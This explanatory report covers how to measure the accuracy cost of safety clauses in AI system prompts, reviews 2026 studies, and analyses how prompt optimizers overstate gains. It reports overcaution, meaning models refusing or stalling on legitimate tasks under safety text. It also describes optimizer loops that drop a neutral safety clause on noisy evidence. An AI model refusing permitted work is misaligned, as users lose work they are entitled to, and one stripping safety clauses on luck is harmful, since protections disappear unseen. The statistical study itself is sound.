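In the four-step example, clause A has an average cost of 50 points, but the interaction is 100 points, so the average alone would be misleading. The design is efficient because every response contributes to the estimates for both clauses. An interaction is harder to detect than an average cost of the same size. If all four cells are equally noisy, its standard error is twice as large, so detecting it takes four times as many items.

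Hu and colleagues tested their reading rule and a ban on written reasoning in a two-by-two design. They had assumed the ban would improve safety. With the rule in place, the ban changed accuracy on the eye charts by at most 2.3 points. Without the rule, removing the ban lowered accuracy on one chart and raised it on another. In a second test on mammograms, removing the ban lowered accuracy by 25 points for one orientation, but that was only four of 16 images.

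*OffTopicEval* (2025) built up a system prompt one paragraph at a time. Llama-3.3-70B refused 18% of off-topic questions with one paragraph, 75% with six and 71% with eight, while its accuracy on relevant questions stayed between 96% and 99%. The paper attributes the change in refusals to prompt length, but every step also added new content, so the design can't separate the two effects. Even a factorial design has this problem unless a placebo of equal length replaces each absent clause.

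### Where the lost points went

A task can fail because the model refuses or stops, because the scorer can't read the answer, or because the answer is wrong. These categories cover every failure, so the clause cost equals the sum of the changes in each category. The table shows an invented breakdown of the 40 and 44 failures in the office-assistant example.

| Outcome | Without clause | With clause | Change | What to try if it rises |
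|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused or stopped | 4 | 9 | +5 | Narrow the clause or state exceptions |
| Unreadable | 6 | 8 | +2 | Repair the scorer or raise the length limit |
| Wrong | 30 | 27 | −3 | Reword or move the clause |
| All failures | 40 | 44 | +4 | |

In percentage points, the cost is 2.5 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 2.0. Wrong answers fell, perhaps because the assistant now refuses some tasks that it used to get wrong. Deleting the clause to recover the unreadable answers would remove its protection unnecessarily, because a better scorer could recover them.

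Cut-off answers can reverse a conclusion. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model that learned from a stronger teacher also picked up the teacher's long-winded style. The share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, which made the most effective training method look like the most destructive.

Dropping failed responses does not solve the problem. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that models refused at different rates under different prompts, so the remaining answers were not comparable. Hu and colleagues excluded unreadable answers but reported how many each arm had, which was at most 5 of 64. If 45 of 64 answers are right, excluding five unreadable ones raises the score from 70% to 76%.

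Rewording a clause to reduce refusals may lead the model to accept more harmful requests along with the legitimate ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separated models' willingness to refuse from their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, and found that prompts mainly changed the willingness. The developer should therefore retest a reworded clause on both legitimate and harmful requests, with enough items in each category. Xu and colleagues saw a 10-point safety drop with 10 prompts that disappeared with 50.

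### A protocol for one clause

Preregistration means recording the design and decision rules before collecting data, so that nobody can choose the most convenient wording or threshold afterwards. It can commit researchers to reporting a result they didn't want. For example, Hu and colleagues had required a gain of at least 15 points in their mammogram test and observed 14.1, so they reported the prediction as unsupported, even though the gain was clearly above zero in a later analysis.

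The following protocol tests the office assistant's instruction to confirm deletions.

- **Arms.** There are four: no clause, the clause, a placebo clause and a no-op edit.
- **Wordings.** The developer writes ten sets of prompts. Each has its own paraphrase of the base prompt, the clause and the placebo, and its own no-op edit. The clause and placebo come early in five sets and at the end in the other five.
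- **Items.** She assigns 300 different legitimate tasks to each set, 3,000 in all, and spreads the deletion tasks evenly. A simulated user says yes when the assistant asks for confirmation, so asking isn't itself a failure.
- **Runs.** Each arm attempts each task once, in random order, which makes 12,000 responses.
- **Primary comparison.** This is accuracy without the clause minus accuracy with it. She calculates the cost in each set and averages the ten costs. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √10, and the 90% interval is the average ± 1.83 standard errors.
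- **Equivalence bound.** The bound is 2 points.

The earlier sample-size formula gives about 2,240 items for a discordance rate of 10% and wording noise of 1 point. The protocol uses 3,000 because ten sets give only a rough estimate of the noise. With 3,000 items, the study has about an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss if the true loss is zero, and about the same chance of detecting a loss if the true loss is 2 points.

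The decision rules, applied from the top of the table, are as follows.

| No clause minus clause | Placebo minus clause | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Interval entirely below 2 | Any result | Keep the clause, because its cost is within the bound |
| Interval entirely above 0 | Interval entirely above 0 | Attribute the loss to the content and use the split of failures to choose a remedy |
| Interval entirely above 0 | Any other result | Don't blame the content; shorten, reword or move the clause and test again |
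| Any other result | Any result | Inconclusive; keep the clause and collect more data |

The developer uses the no-op arm to check the procedure. If that arm's average difference from the no-clause arm lies outside a 99% interval around zero, she looks for a fault, such as a change of model version partway through, before interpreting anything else.

Before the main run, she fixes the text of all 40 prompts, the tasks and their assignment to sets, the model version and settings, the step and length limits, the scoring rules and the decision table. She can do this by publishing a hash of each file, as Hu and colleagues did. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes. Whoever scores the answers should not know which arm each answer came from. A pilot on separate tasks can reveal a faulty placebo or a higher discordance rate than expected, and she records any resulting change and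 the reason for it before the main run.

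## Do published cost measurements exceed the noise?

In three 2026 studies that ran AI agents with and without safety text, most of the measured costs are too small, or rest on too few test items, to distinguish from noise. The clear exceptions are two very large drops in a robot's success rate after about 100 and more than 400 words were added to its instructions. A 5.8-point cost in a test of office agents exceeds item sampling error, but only for one version of the text. None of the studies compared its safety text with a matching placebo clause or tested several paraphrases of it. Three studies are too few to establish what safety prompts usually cost, but they can show whether costs of this kind are detectable.

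### Sorting the results

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) added safety prompts to a simulated kitchen robot's instructions. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave office agents reminders and checklists about verifying that a request was permitted. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave tool-using agents a system prompt that described common attacks. All three measured success on legitimate tasks, so the differences are costs of safety clauses, although some of the added texts are far longer than a single clause.

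A cost whose 95% interval includes zero can't be distinguished from zero. If the interval excludes zero, the cost could still come from the choice of words. At the 2.8-point floor calculated earlier, two independently worded prompts differ by more than 5.5 points about one time in 20. A cost therefore has to be well above 5.5 points before wording noise becomes an unlikely explanation.

The table gives costs in percentage points. Zhao and Lin published their intervals. The intervals for the other two studies are calculated from the published success rates, as if all runs were independent.

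| Safety text | Study | Models | Tasks | Runs per arm | Cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short safety prompt | Huang and colleagues | 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 17.5 | 14.9 to 20.1 |
| Long safety prompt | Huang and colleagues | 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 37.0 | 34.8 to 39.2 |
| Task checklist, added to supplied facts | Zhao and Lin | 3 | 29 | 174 | 5.8 | 1.1 to 10.3 |
| Task checklist, added to default prompt | Zhao and Lin | 3 | 29 | 174 | 5.8 | 0.0 to 12.1 |
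| Generic checklist | Zhao and Lin | 3 | 29 | 174 | 5.2 | −0.6 to 10.9 |
| Reminder, facts in one record | Zhao and Lin | 6 | 29 | 348 | 0.6 | −2.9 to 4.0 |
| Reminder, facts in several records | Zhao and Lin | 6 | 29 | 348 | 2.6 | −1.4 to 6.6 |
| Attack descriptions | Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 56 | 8.9 | −7.2 to 25.1 |
| Attack descriptions | Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | 56 | 56 | 5.4 | −13.1 to 23.8 |
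| Attack descriptions | Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 56 | 56 | 0.0 | −18.4 to 18.4 |
| Attack descriptions | Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 56 | 56 | −3.6 | −21.5 to 14.3 |

### Drops too large for wording noise

Huang and colleagues tested a version of GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA model that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements. With the ordinary instruction, it succeeded in 43.9% of its attempts at kitchen tasks. The success rate fell to 26.4% with a short safety prompt to put safety ahead of success and to pause or stop when uncertain. It fell to 6.9% with a long prompt that listed eight kinds of hazard, such as unstable grasps and contaminated utensils.

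The intervals assume that the prompt experiment followed the paper's usual protocol of 50 attempts at each of 50 tasks. Attempts at the same task resemble one another, so the real intervals are probably wider. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 10.8, and the margin on the short prompt's cost would grow from 2.6 points to about 8.6. The interval would still exclude zero unless the correlation were above about 0.9, which would make the 50 attempts at a task nearly identical.

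Wording noise alone could explain the 17.5-point drop only if its standard deviation were about 6 points in each arm, and the 37-point drop only if it were about 13. Ordinary rewordings produce a standard deviation of at most about 2 points. That figure comes from language models answering questions, and a robot model may be more sensitive, but the long prompt's effect is hard to attribute to an unlucky choice of words.

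The experiment can't separate the effect of the prompts' content from the effect of their length. If the model was trained on short commands, 400 extra words of any kind might impair its performance. The longer prompt did more damage, but it also contained more constraints, so that pattern fits both explanations. A control prompt with a hundred words of neutral text about the kitchen would have helped to distinguish them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on how the prompt interacts with the model's training data, and they call the result exploratory.

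The short prompt's benefit is much less certain than its cost. The share of attempts with at least one safety violation fell from 71.8% to 69.4%, a drop of 2.4 points with an interval of about −0.1 to 4.9. With the long prompt it fell to 65.1%, a drop larger than item sampling error. Some of that improvement may come from the robot doing less, since a robot that stalls early has fewer chances to act unsafely.

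### A cost that rests on one wording

Each of Zhao and Lin's tasks has one version in which company records permit the requested action and another in which they forbid it. In one example, a supervisor asks an assistant to approve a payment, and a policy notice determines whether the amount is within the supervisor's limit. Zhao and Lin measure the clause's cost on the permitted versions, where the agent should finish the task.

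Three models (GPT 6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Seed 2.1 Turbo) attempted 29 such tasks with the evidence arranged in two ways, for 174 permitted runs per prompt. The agents completed 159 of these runs when the prompt supplied the relevant records, and 149 when it also listed the checks the task required. On the forbidden versions, the checklist raised the number of runs without harm only from 169 to 170.

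The interval of 1.1 to 10.3 points comes from resampling whole tasks, so it accounts for the similarity of results within a task. But Zhao and Lin ran many comparisons, and this one does not appear to be among the 15 they corrected for multiple testing. Its p-value is about 0.014 by the normal approximation, and it would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for even five tests.

The size of the cost is even less certain. The standard error is about 2.3 points. In the earlier calculation for a study of almost the same precision, significant estimates averaged just under 6 points whether the true cost was 1 point or 2. An estimate of 5.8 points is therefore typical of a study like this that detects a true cost of only 1 or 2 points.

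Zhao and Lin also added the same checklist to the default prompt, without the supplied records, and completions fell from 151 to 141. The four prompts form a factorial design, and the checklist reduced completions by 10 both with and without the records. If the errors in the two comparisons were independent, the interval for the average drop would be about 2 to 10 points. The comparisons share the same tasks and models, so that interval is only approximate, but together they make it fairly likely that this checklist really does reduce completions.

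It is less clear how far that cost would carry over to another version of the checklist. If the cost varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval for the checklist added to supplied facts would widen to about −0.2 to 11.8. With a standard deviation of 0.9 points, it would be about 0.9 to 10.7 and still exclude zero. Each task had a checklist suited to its own rules, which should average out some of the variation due to phrasing. But no task had two versions of the same checklist, so the study can't measure how much the phrasing mattered.

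Some of Zhao and Lin's other results show how easily these scores move:

- **Neutral text.** Administrative records with no bearing on the decision raised completion by 5.2 points over the default prompt, almost exactly as much as the checklist lowered it. This gain passed the correction for multiple testing.
- **A repeated run.** The default prompt's score came from the first of two identical rounds. Using both rounds cut the gain from neutral text to 3.5 points, with an interval that included zero. The published completion rates imply that the default prompt scored about 3.4 points higher in the second round, although nothing had changed.
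- **Irrelevant edits.** In a separate experiment, Zhao and Lin changed names, record order and other details that did not affect permission. They measured paired success, which requires an agent to complete the permitted version and avoid harm in the forbidden one. Across six models it fell by only 1.0 point, within the 5-point equivalence bound set in advance. For the three models in the checklist experiment, however, it fell by an average of 4.0 points. The checklist lowered the same measure by 5.8.

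The last comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of tasks and the edits changed the records rather than the prompt. Even so, a loss of 5.8 points is not much larger than the shifts these three models showed after edits that should have made no difference.

### Costs that can't be told from zero

The reminder in Zhao and Lin's larger experiment is the closest of these texts to an ordinary safety clause. It named the necessary check in the user's request, along the lines of asking the agent to verify the requester's approval authority before paying. Six models attempted every task twice. The reminder lowered completion by 0.6 points when one record contained the deciding fact and by 2.6 points when the agent had to combine several records.

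Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are narrow enough to be useful. For the simpler arrangement, the interval's upper end is 4.0 points, so the reminder would pass a non-inferiority test with a bound of 5 points but not one with a bound of 2. For the harder arrangement, a cost of 6 points remains possible.

The generic checklist raised the share of forbidden runs without harm by 6.3 points, an improvement that remained significant after correction, but its 5.2-point cost was within item sampling error. A developer would know that the checklist helped in these tests but not whether it had a cost. The published comparisons with the default prompt may also understate the costs of both checklists, because the default did better in its second round. Measured against both rounds, the generic checklist's cost would be nearly 7 points and the task checklist's about 7.5.

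Chen and colleagues had far less data. They adapted 56 cases from their safety benchmark by removing the hazard and stating what counted as completion. Four open models attempted the cases with the original system prompt and with one that described common attacks. Each case is worth 1.8 points, so the largest drop, 8.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B, means the model completed 12 cases instead of 17.

The paper doesn't report how many cases were discordant, but this drop could not have been significant whatever the number. If the prompt lost five cases and gained none, the exact p-value would be 2 × (½)⁵, or 0.0625. Each case gained would require another case lost to produce the same drop, which would raise the p-value. With 56 cases, the minimum detectable effect is about 11 points if 10% of cases are discordant and about 16 points if 20% are. The higher rate may be more realistic, because the agents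 ran each long task only once, at a temperature of 1.

Averaged over the four models, the cost is 2.7 points, with a rough interval of −6 to 12, so the data don't establish that there is a cost. Chen and colleagues say the effect depends on the model, but the data don't establish that either. The largest difference between models, 12.5 points between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, has a margin of error of about 24 points if the runs are treated as independent.

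The paper also tests the safety prompt on 20 tasks from MCP-Bench, another test of tool use. Scores changed by between −0.028 and +0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B improved on the first set but got slightly worse on this one, while both Llama models got worse on both. The paper doesn't give the task-level scores needed to calculate an interval.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt caused no uniform loss but that some models showed moderate degradation. The first conclusion accurately describes the scores, though it isn't evidence that the prompt is harmless. In the second, they treat drops of three and five cases as established effects, but even a true drop of 8.9 points would take roughly 90 to 190 cases to detect reliably.

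### A length limit in Claude Code

A length limit in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, raises the same measurement questions, although it was unrelated to safety. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. It passed Anthropic's internal tests and was in use from 16 to 20 April 2026. Anthropic withdrew it after a 3% drop on one evaluation in a broader set.

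Anthropic discloses the exact wording, the dates and that the drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It doesn't name the evaluation or give the item count, the number of runs or the interval. It also doesn't specify whether 3% means percentage points or a relative change. If the tool had been solving 80% of the tasks, a relative drop of 3% would be 2.4 percentage points.

A 3-point drop with 10% of items discordant would be significant with about 420 items. A study would need about 860 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of that size.

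The chance of a false positive also depends on how many evaluations Anthropic ran. If it ran ten independent evaluations and the line had no effect, there would be about a 22% chance of a significant drop in at least one. Seeing the drop in two models makes a fluke less likely, but the results aren't fully independent because both models received the same wording and probably the same test items.

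User complaints add limited support because they began in early March, well before the length limit. Claude Code also had two other faults by then or soon after, a lower default level of reasoning and a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic also says the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, and removing one line at a time can't separate their effects.

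Without an item count or a confidence interval, it's unclear whether the 3% drop exceeds item sampling error. Withdrawing the line that limited wordiness was still sensible, because such a limit protects nobody from harm and is easy to restore, but the same evidence would be a much weaker reason to delete a safety clause.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. That should catch more harmful changes, but the post doesn't mention a threshold or a correction for the number of tests.

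### Placebos and alternative wordings

Of the three studies, only Zhao and Lin's included anything like a placebo, and it controlled for the supplied facts but not for the checklist. The placebo was a set of neutral records roughly as long as the real ones. Completion was 4.6 points higher with the real facts than with the default prompt, but it was 5.2 points higher with the neutral records, so the apparent gain can't be credited to the facts. Safety was 8.6 points higher with the real facts than with the neutral records, with an interval of 2.9 to 14.9.

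The checklist test had no neutral-text control. The checklist added about 80 tokens to the prompt, and a neutral list of the same length might also have lowered completion. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues used neutral text, and Anthropic's post doesn't mention any.

None of the three studies tested several paraphrases of one safety text. Chen and colleagues measured the cost of a single prompt. Huang and colleagues used two prompts, and Zhao and Lin used a reminder and two kinds of checklist, but these differ in content and length as well as wording, so the spread of their costs can't be used to estimate wording noise.

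Zhao and Lin could have run the missing control for their checklist with only 174 more permitted runs. In those runs, the prompt would have contained the supplied facts and a list of checks for a kind of request that never arises in the tasks.

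## How does an optimizer mistake noise for a gain?

Prompt optimizers, which rewrite prompts automatically, often judge each edit on a small set of test items, where an edit can easily raise the score by luck. On 40 items, removing a clause that has no effect on accuracy raises the score about 40% of the time, so an optimizer that keeps trying the removal will probably accept it eventually. The optimizer's own scores then overstate its progress. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran optimization loops of this kind with 16 test items and found that the final scores exceeded accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 points.

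### The loop

Most optimizers repeat the same few steps:

1. A language model, the proposer, reads the current prompt, often with some tasks that the prompt failed, and writes one or more edited versions.
2. The optimizer scores each version on the selection set, which is the set of items it uses to compare prompts.
3. If the best version scores higher than the current prompt, it replaces the current prompt. Otherwise the optimizer discards it.
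4. The loop starts again from whichever prompt survived.

Step 3 is the acceptance rule. This version uses greedy acceptance, accepting any increase, even one extra correct answer in 40.

GEPA and MIPROv2, two optimizers in the DSPy programming library, vary this loop. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) uses a model to analyze failures in small batches of training tasks and rewrite the instruction. It tries each rewrite on a small batch before scoring it on the full selection set, which is called the validation set in GEPA. It keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single one and returns the prompt with the highest validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of candidate instructions first, then searches them by Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores so far to decide what to try next. Both choose the final prompt by its score on a limited set of items that they use repeatedly.

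The check in step 3 may block fewer bad edits than expected. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared loops that accept every rewrite with loops that take the best of three and keep it only if it beats the current prompt on 50 validation questions. Their main tests found no significant benefit from the check, but had little statistical power, with only five runs per checked version. The check did help on a set of logic puzzles where a model critic supplied the feedback. In a follow-up on those puzzles, choosing among five rewrites beat accepting every rewrite (p = 0.0014), but checking a single rewrite did not do significantly better (p = 0.44), so the benefit there seems to have come from having more rewrites to choose from.

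### Removing a clause that has no effect on accuracy

Suppose an optimizer is working on the office assistant's prompt with a selection set of 40 legitimate tasks. It proposes removing the confirmation clause. The clause has no effect on average accuracy, but the two prompts give different results on 10% of items. Each item then has a 5% chance of counting for the removal, a 5% chance of counting against it and a 90% chance of making no difference. The probability of a tie is

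P(tie) = Σₖ [40! / (k! k! (40 − 2k)!)] × 0.05²ᵏ × 0.90⁴⁰⁻²ᵏ ≈ 0.205,

where k is the number of items on each side. The remaining 0.795 splits evenly between the two prompts, so the shorter prompt wins with probability 0.40, and greedy acceptance keeps the removal.

If the clause survives, the proposer may generate the same removal again later. If the optimizer tests each proposal on 40 fresh items, the clause survives five proposals with probability 0.602⁵, or about 8%, so the optimizer has a 92% chance of removing it. An optimizer that also accepts ties, for instance to keep prompts short, has a 60% chance of removing the clause at the first attempt and a 99% chance within five.

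When a neutral removal does win, it wins by about two items on average. This would appear in the optimizer's log as a gain of 5 points, which would not look marginal.

A larger selection set doesn't solve this problem. The table gives the chance that greedy acceptance keeps a removal when 10% of items are discordant.

| True effect of the removal on accuracy | 40 items | 400 items |
|---|---|---|
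| Gains 2 points | 56% | 88% |
| None | 40% | 47% |
| Loses 2 points | 25% | 9% |

With more items, the optimizer detects real gains and losses much more reliably. But the chance of removing a clause with no effect rises towards 50% because ties become rarer. Greedy acceptance doesn't require evidence that a clause lowers performance before removing it.

### Choosing the best of several edits

Optimizers often write several edits at once and keep the one with the highest score, which adds a second source of error. That edit was probably lucky on the items used to test it, so its score overstates its quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

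In the 40-item example, the measured gain of a neutral edit has a standard error of √(0.10/40), or 5 points. The largest of four independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03. If the edits' errors are independent, the best of four neutral edits would therefore appear to gain about 5 points on average, and the best of 16 almost 9.

Their errors are not fully independent, because the optimizer compares all the edits with the same current prompt on the same items. If the current prompt happens to do badly on those items, every edit looks good. Hu and Tang therefore split the measured gain of edit k into three parts:

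measured gain = Δₖ + c + ηₖ.

Here Δₖ is the edit's true effect, c is the error that all edits in the round share, and ηₖ is the edit's own error. Let s be the standard deviation of the true effects and e that of the edits' own errors. The measured gain of the best-scoring edit then exceeds its true gain by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ, where σ² = s² + e² and h² = s²/σ².

σ is the spread of the measured gains within a round, h² is the share of that spread that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum from before (1.03 for four edits). The formula assumes normal distributions and a fresh selection set, on which the shared error averages zero.

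If all four edits are neutral, h² is zero and the overstatement is e × κ. In Hu and Tang's runs, the edits' own errors made up about half of the error variance. With the same share in the 40-item example, e would be about 3.5 points and the overstatement about 3.6 points instead of 5. If the true effects also varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the overstatement would fall to about 2.1 points, because the top-scoring edit would more often be the best one.

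The formula describes the best-scoring edit before the optimizer decides whether to keep it. Greedy acceptance then discards edits that scored below the current prompt, which further inflates the average measured gain of those it keeps. If a single edit really lowers accuracy by one standard error, 5 points in the example, and greedy acceptance keeps it, its measured gain overstates its true effect by an average of 1.53 standard errors, or 7.6 points. On average, the log would show this harmful edit as a gain of about 2.6 points.

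### Measurements in loops that rewrite a prompt

Hu and Tang tested the model on loops in which Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school maths problems). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In the main study, runs lasted 20 rounds, with up to four rewrites per round. Hu and Tang measured true effects on 600 held-out items per task, which the loop never used to choose a prompt.

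A set of diagnostic runs scored every rewrite on the held-out items. First-round rewrites of the one-sentence instruction were often real improvements, including 75 to 100% of those on TREC. In later rounds, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current prompt, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task, so the optimizer was choosing mostly among harmful edits. When it chose a winner using 16 selection items, the winner's real lead over the average rewrite in its round was only 1 to 51% of its measured lead.

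In the main study, the formula predicted the overstatement well on average. For the 72 edits that greedy loops kept in their first round, the measured gain exceeded the held-out gain by 9.1 points with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The formula, using assumptions about true effects from earlier pilot runs, predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. It was much less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, for example, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the formula predicted 7.0, although that comparison included only four edits.

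The main study had five preregistered hypotheses and eight runs per condition. Its clearest result was that a loop's final score overstates held-out accuracy by less as the selection set grows. The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, Banking77 (p = 0.058).

The other hypotheses had less support. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better prompts as well as less inflated scores. Larger sets did produce better prompts on TREC, where the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256, but they made no significant difference on GSM8K. Hu and Tang also expected greedy loops with 16 items to make the prompt worse on Banking77, as had seemed to happen in their exploratory runs. The loops replaced the prompt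 12 times in eight runs and ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction, which is indistinguishable from no change, while their selection scores rose by 12.5 points. The last two hypotheses, about stricter acceptance rules, also failed.

### Reusing the selection set

The 92% figure for five proposals assumes that each proposal is scored on new items, but most optimizers use the same items every round. If the model's answers are repeatable, an identical removal then gets the same score each time, so proposing it again doesn't make it more likely to be accepted. But a proposer tends to write a different prompt each round, and any of these may leave out the clause. The chance of losing the clause over five such rounds is probably between 40% and 92%.

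Reuse also raises the score that later edits have to beat, because a lucky edit keeps its lucky score when it becomes the current prompt. If two of the current prompt's correct answers were lucky, a neutral edit that doesn't share that luck starts two items behind, and its chance of winning on 40 items falls from 40% to about 10%. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

Hu and Tang's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. In the loops with 16 items, the luck in the current prompt's score grew from an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. Edits that replaced an already selected prompt overstated their gains by 5.2 points, while the fresh-set model would give 9.7. Hu and Tang also tried drawing new items each round, in one setting with three runs. These loops kept about twice as many edits as the loops that reused items (33 compared with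 16), and a larger share of those edits were harmful (39% compared with 25%). Their final held-out gain was also smaller, at 14.4 points compared with 21.3. However, the difference in harmful shares was not significant, and the loops with new items had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. Reusing a set seems to make the score less reliable, but it may also make the optimizer more cautious about accepting edits.

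I doubt that this caution protects a safety clause much. Lock-in depends on the new prompt losing the old one's luck, which is plausible for a complete rewrite. But removing one sentence leaves the rest of the wording unchanged, so the shorter prompt may keep most of the luck, and its odds may be close to the original 40%.

Some optimizers reuse the scores as well as the items. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, describe an optimizer that scores each prompt once and stores the result for as long as the prompt stays in contention. The best stored score therefore never falls, which guarantees that the returned prompt never scores below the original on the validation set. But they note that this score is biased upward because it is the highest in the whole search, and that the prompt's score on a separate test set is free of this bias. The guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy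 on new tasks.

As an alternative, they consider scoring every surviving prompt again on new items at each step. For a search that keeps four prompts and makes three edits of each, their bound requires at least 145 items per step to limit the chance of a drop of more than 20 points to 5%. That is a worst-case figure, but it is larger than most of the batches they used.

### Stricter acceptance rules

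Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules in complete runs:

- **McNemar's test** keeps an edit only if it beats the current prompt at the 0.05 level, in a one-sided test.
- **Select-then-confirm** picks the best edit on one half of the selection set and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half.
- **A calibrated threshold** uses pilot runs to estimate how often rewrites help and by how much, then keeps an edit only if its estimated true gain is positive.

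The table shows results with 16 selection items. A harmful edit is one that lowered held-out accuracy, and gains are in points of held-out accuracy.

| Rule | Edits kept in 32 runs | Harmful edits | Gain, TREC (1.5B) | Gain, TREC (7B) | Gain, Banking77 | Gain, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 19 | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| McNemar's test | 3 | 0 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
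| Calibrated threshold | 50 | 15 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance overall. On average, the calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance (p = 0.06), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower (p = 0.19).

This was disappointing because the calibrated threshold had looked better in a separate analysis of single decisions on fresh 16-item sets. Greedy decisions lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while decisions with the threshold raised it by 0.28. Most of that advantage came from keeping an edit in 8% of decisions instead of 44%, since nearly 60% of the edits that either rule kept were harmful. A sequential test, which checks the evidence after each item, also avoided greedy acceptance's loss in that analysis.

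A cautious acceptance test can lose accuracy over a complete run in a way that isn't visible from single decisions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt can add many points, and a test that rejects it for lack of evidence loses those points. McNemar's test kept almost no rewrites with 16 items, and it scored about 7 and 12 points lower than greedy acceptance on TREC. Keeping no rewrites was the right choice on Banking77, where there was little to gain.

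A developer with a carefully written system prompt is probably closer to the Banking77 case. The comparison also scores rules only by accuracy, so a rule isn't penalized for wrongly removing a neutral safety clause. Of the four rules, only McNemar's test kept no harmful edits in these runs, which may matter more to such a developer than the points lost on TREC.

### Overstated scores from GEPA and MIPROv2

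Hu and Tang next tested whether the same thing happens when the starting prompt is already good. They had a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, improve an instruction that one of its own earlier runs had produced. Over eight runs with 16 selection items, the loops reported average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by only 0.2 on Banking77. With 256 items, the loops reported gains of 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added the second half of these runs after seeing results from the first, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

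They then ran GEPA and MIPROv2 with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B writing the instructions. The table compares the gain in validation score with the gain on the 600 held-out items, both in points and averaged over five runs.

| Optimizer and starting prompt | Task | Reported, 16 items | Held-out, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Held-out, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
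| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, already optimized | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, already optimized | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, GEPA reported a 25-point gain for prompts it had improved by only a few points, so developers shouldn't treat the gain in validation score as the size of the improvement. This doesn't contradict GEPA's published results, because the original GEPA paper measured accuracy on separate test sets.

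A larger validation set did not give GEPA a better prompt. Scoring a candidate takes fewer calls on a small set, so with the same budget GEPA built a pool of 91 prompts with 16 items and only 9 with 256. The extra search seems to have made up for the noisier choice among candidates. MIPROv2 searched nearly the same instructions with both set sizes, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain. In three of its ten runs with 16 items, between six and nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 returned the first of them, the original prompt.

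The formula for the winner's curse predicts how GEPA's overstatement changes with the size of the set, but where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. Hu and Tang attribute the excess to GEPA's pool, whose members have already passed a selection on the same items.

The same gap appears outside short classification tasks, in an agent that writes research reports. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to tune the agent's two system prompts, with 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks. The score, from 0 to 1, combined a check of the answer with model judges' ratings of the citations. The winning prompts raised this score by 0.202 on the validation tasks but only 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks. In two further runs, the validation gain exceeded the held-out gain by 0.160 and 0.034.

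Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gap came from choosing among candidates on a small sample with a noisy judge. Memorization seems to explain little of it, even though training questions with their answers filled nearly half of the winning prompts. When the prompts were tested on those same questions, the score rose by only 0.090. The validation tasks also shared no topics with the training tasks, so memorized answers could hardly have helped there.

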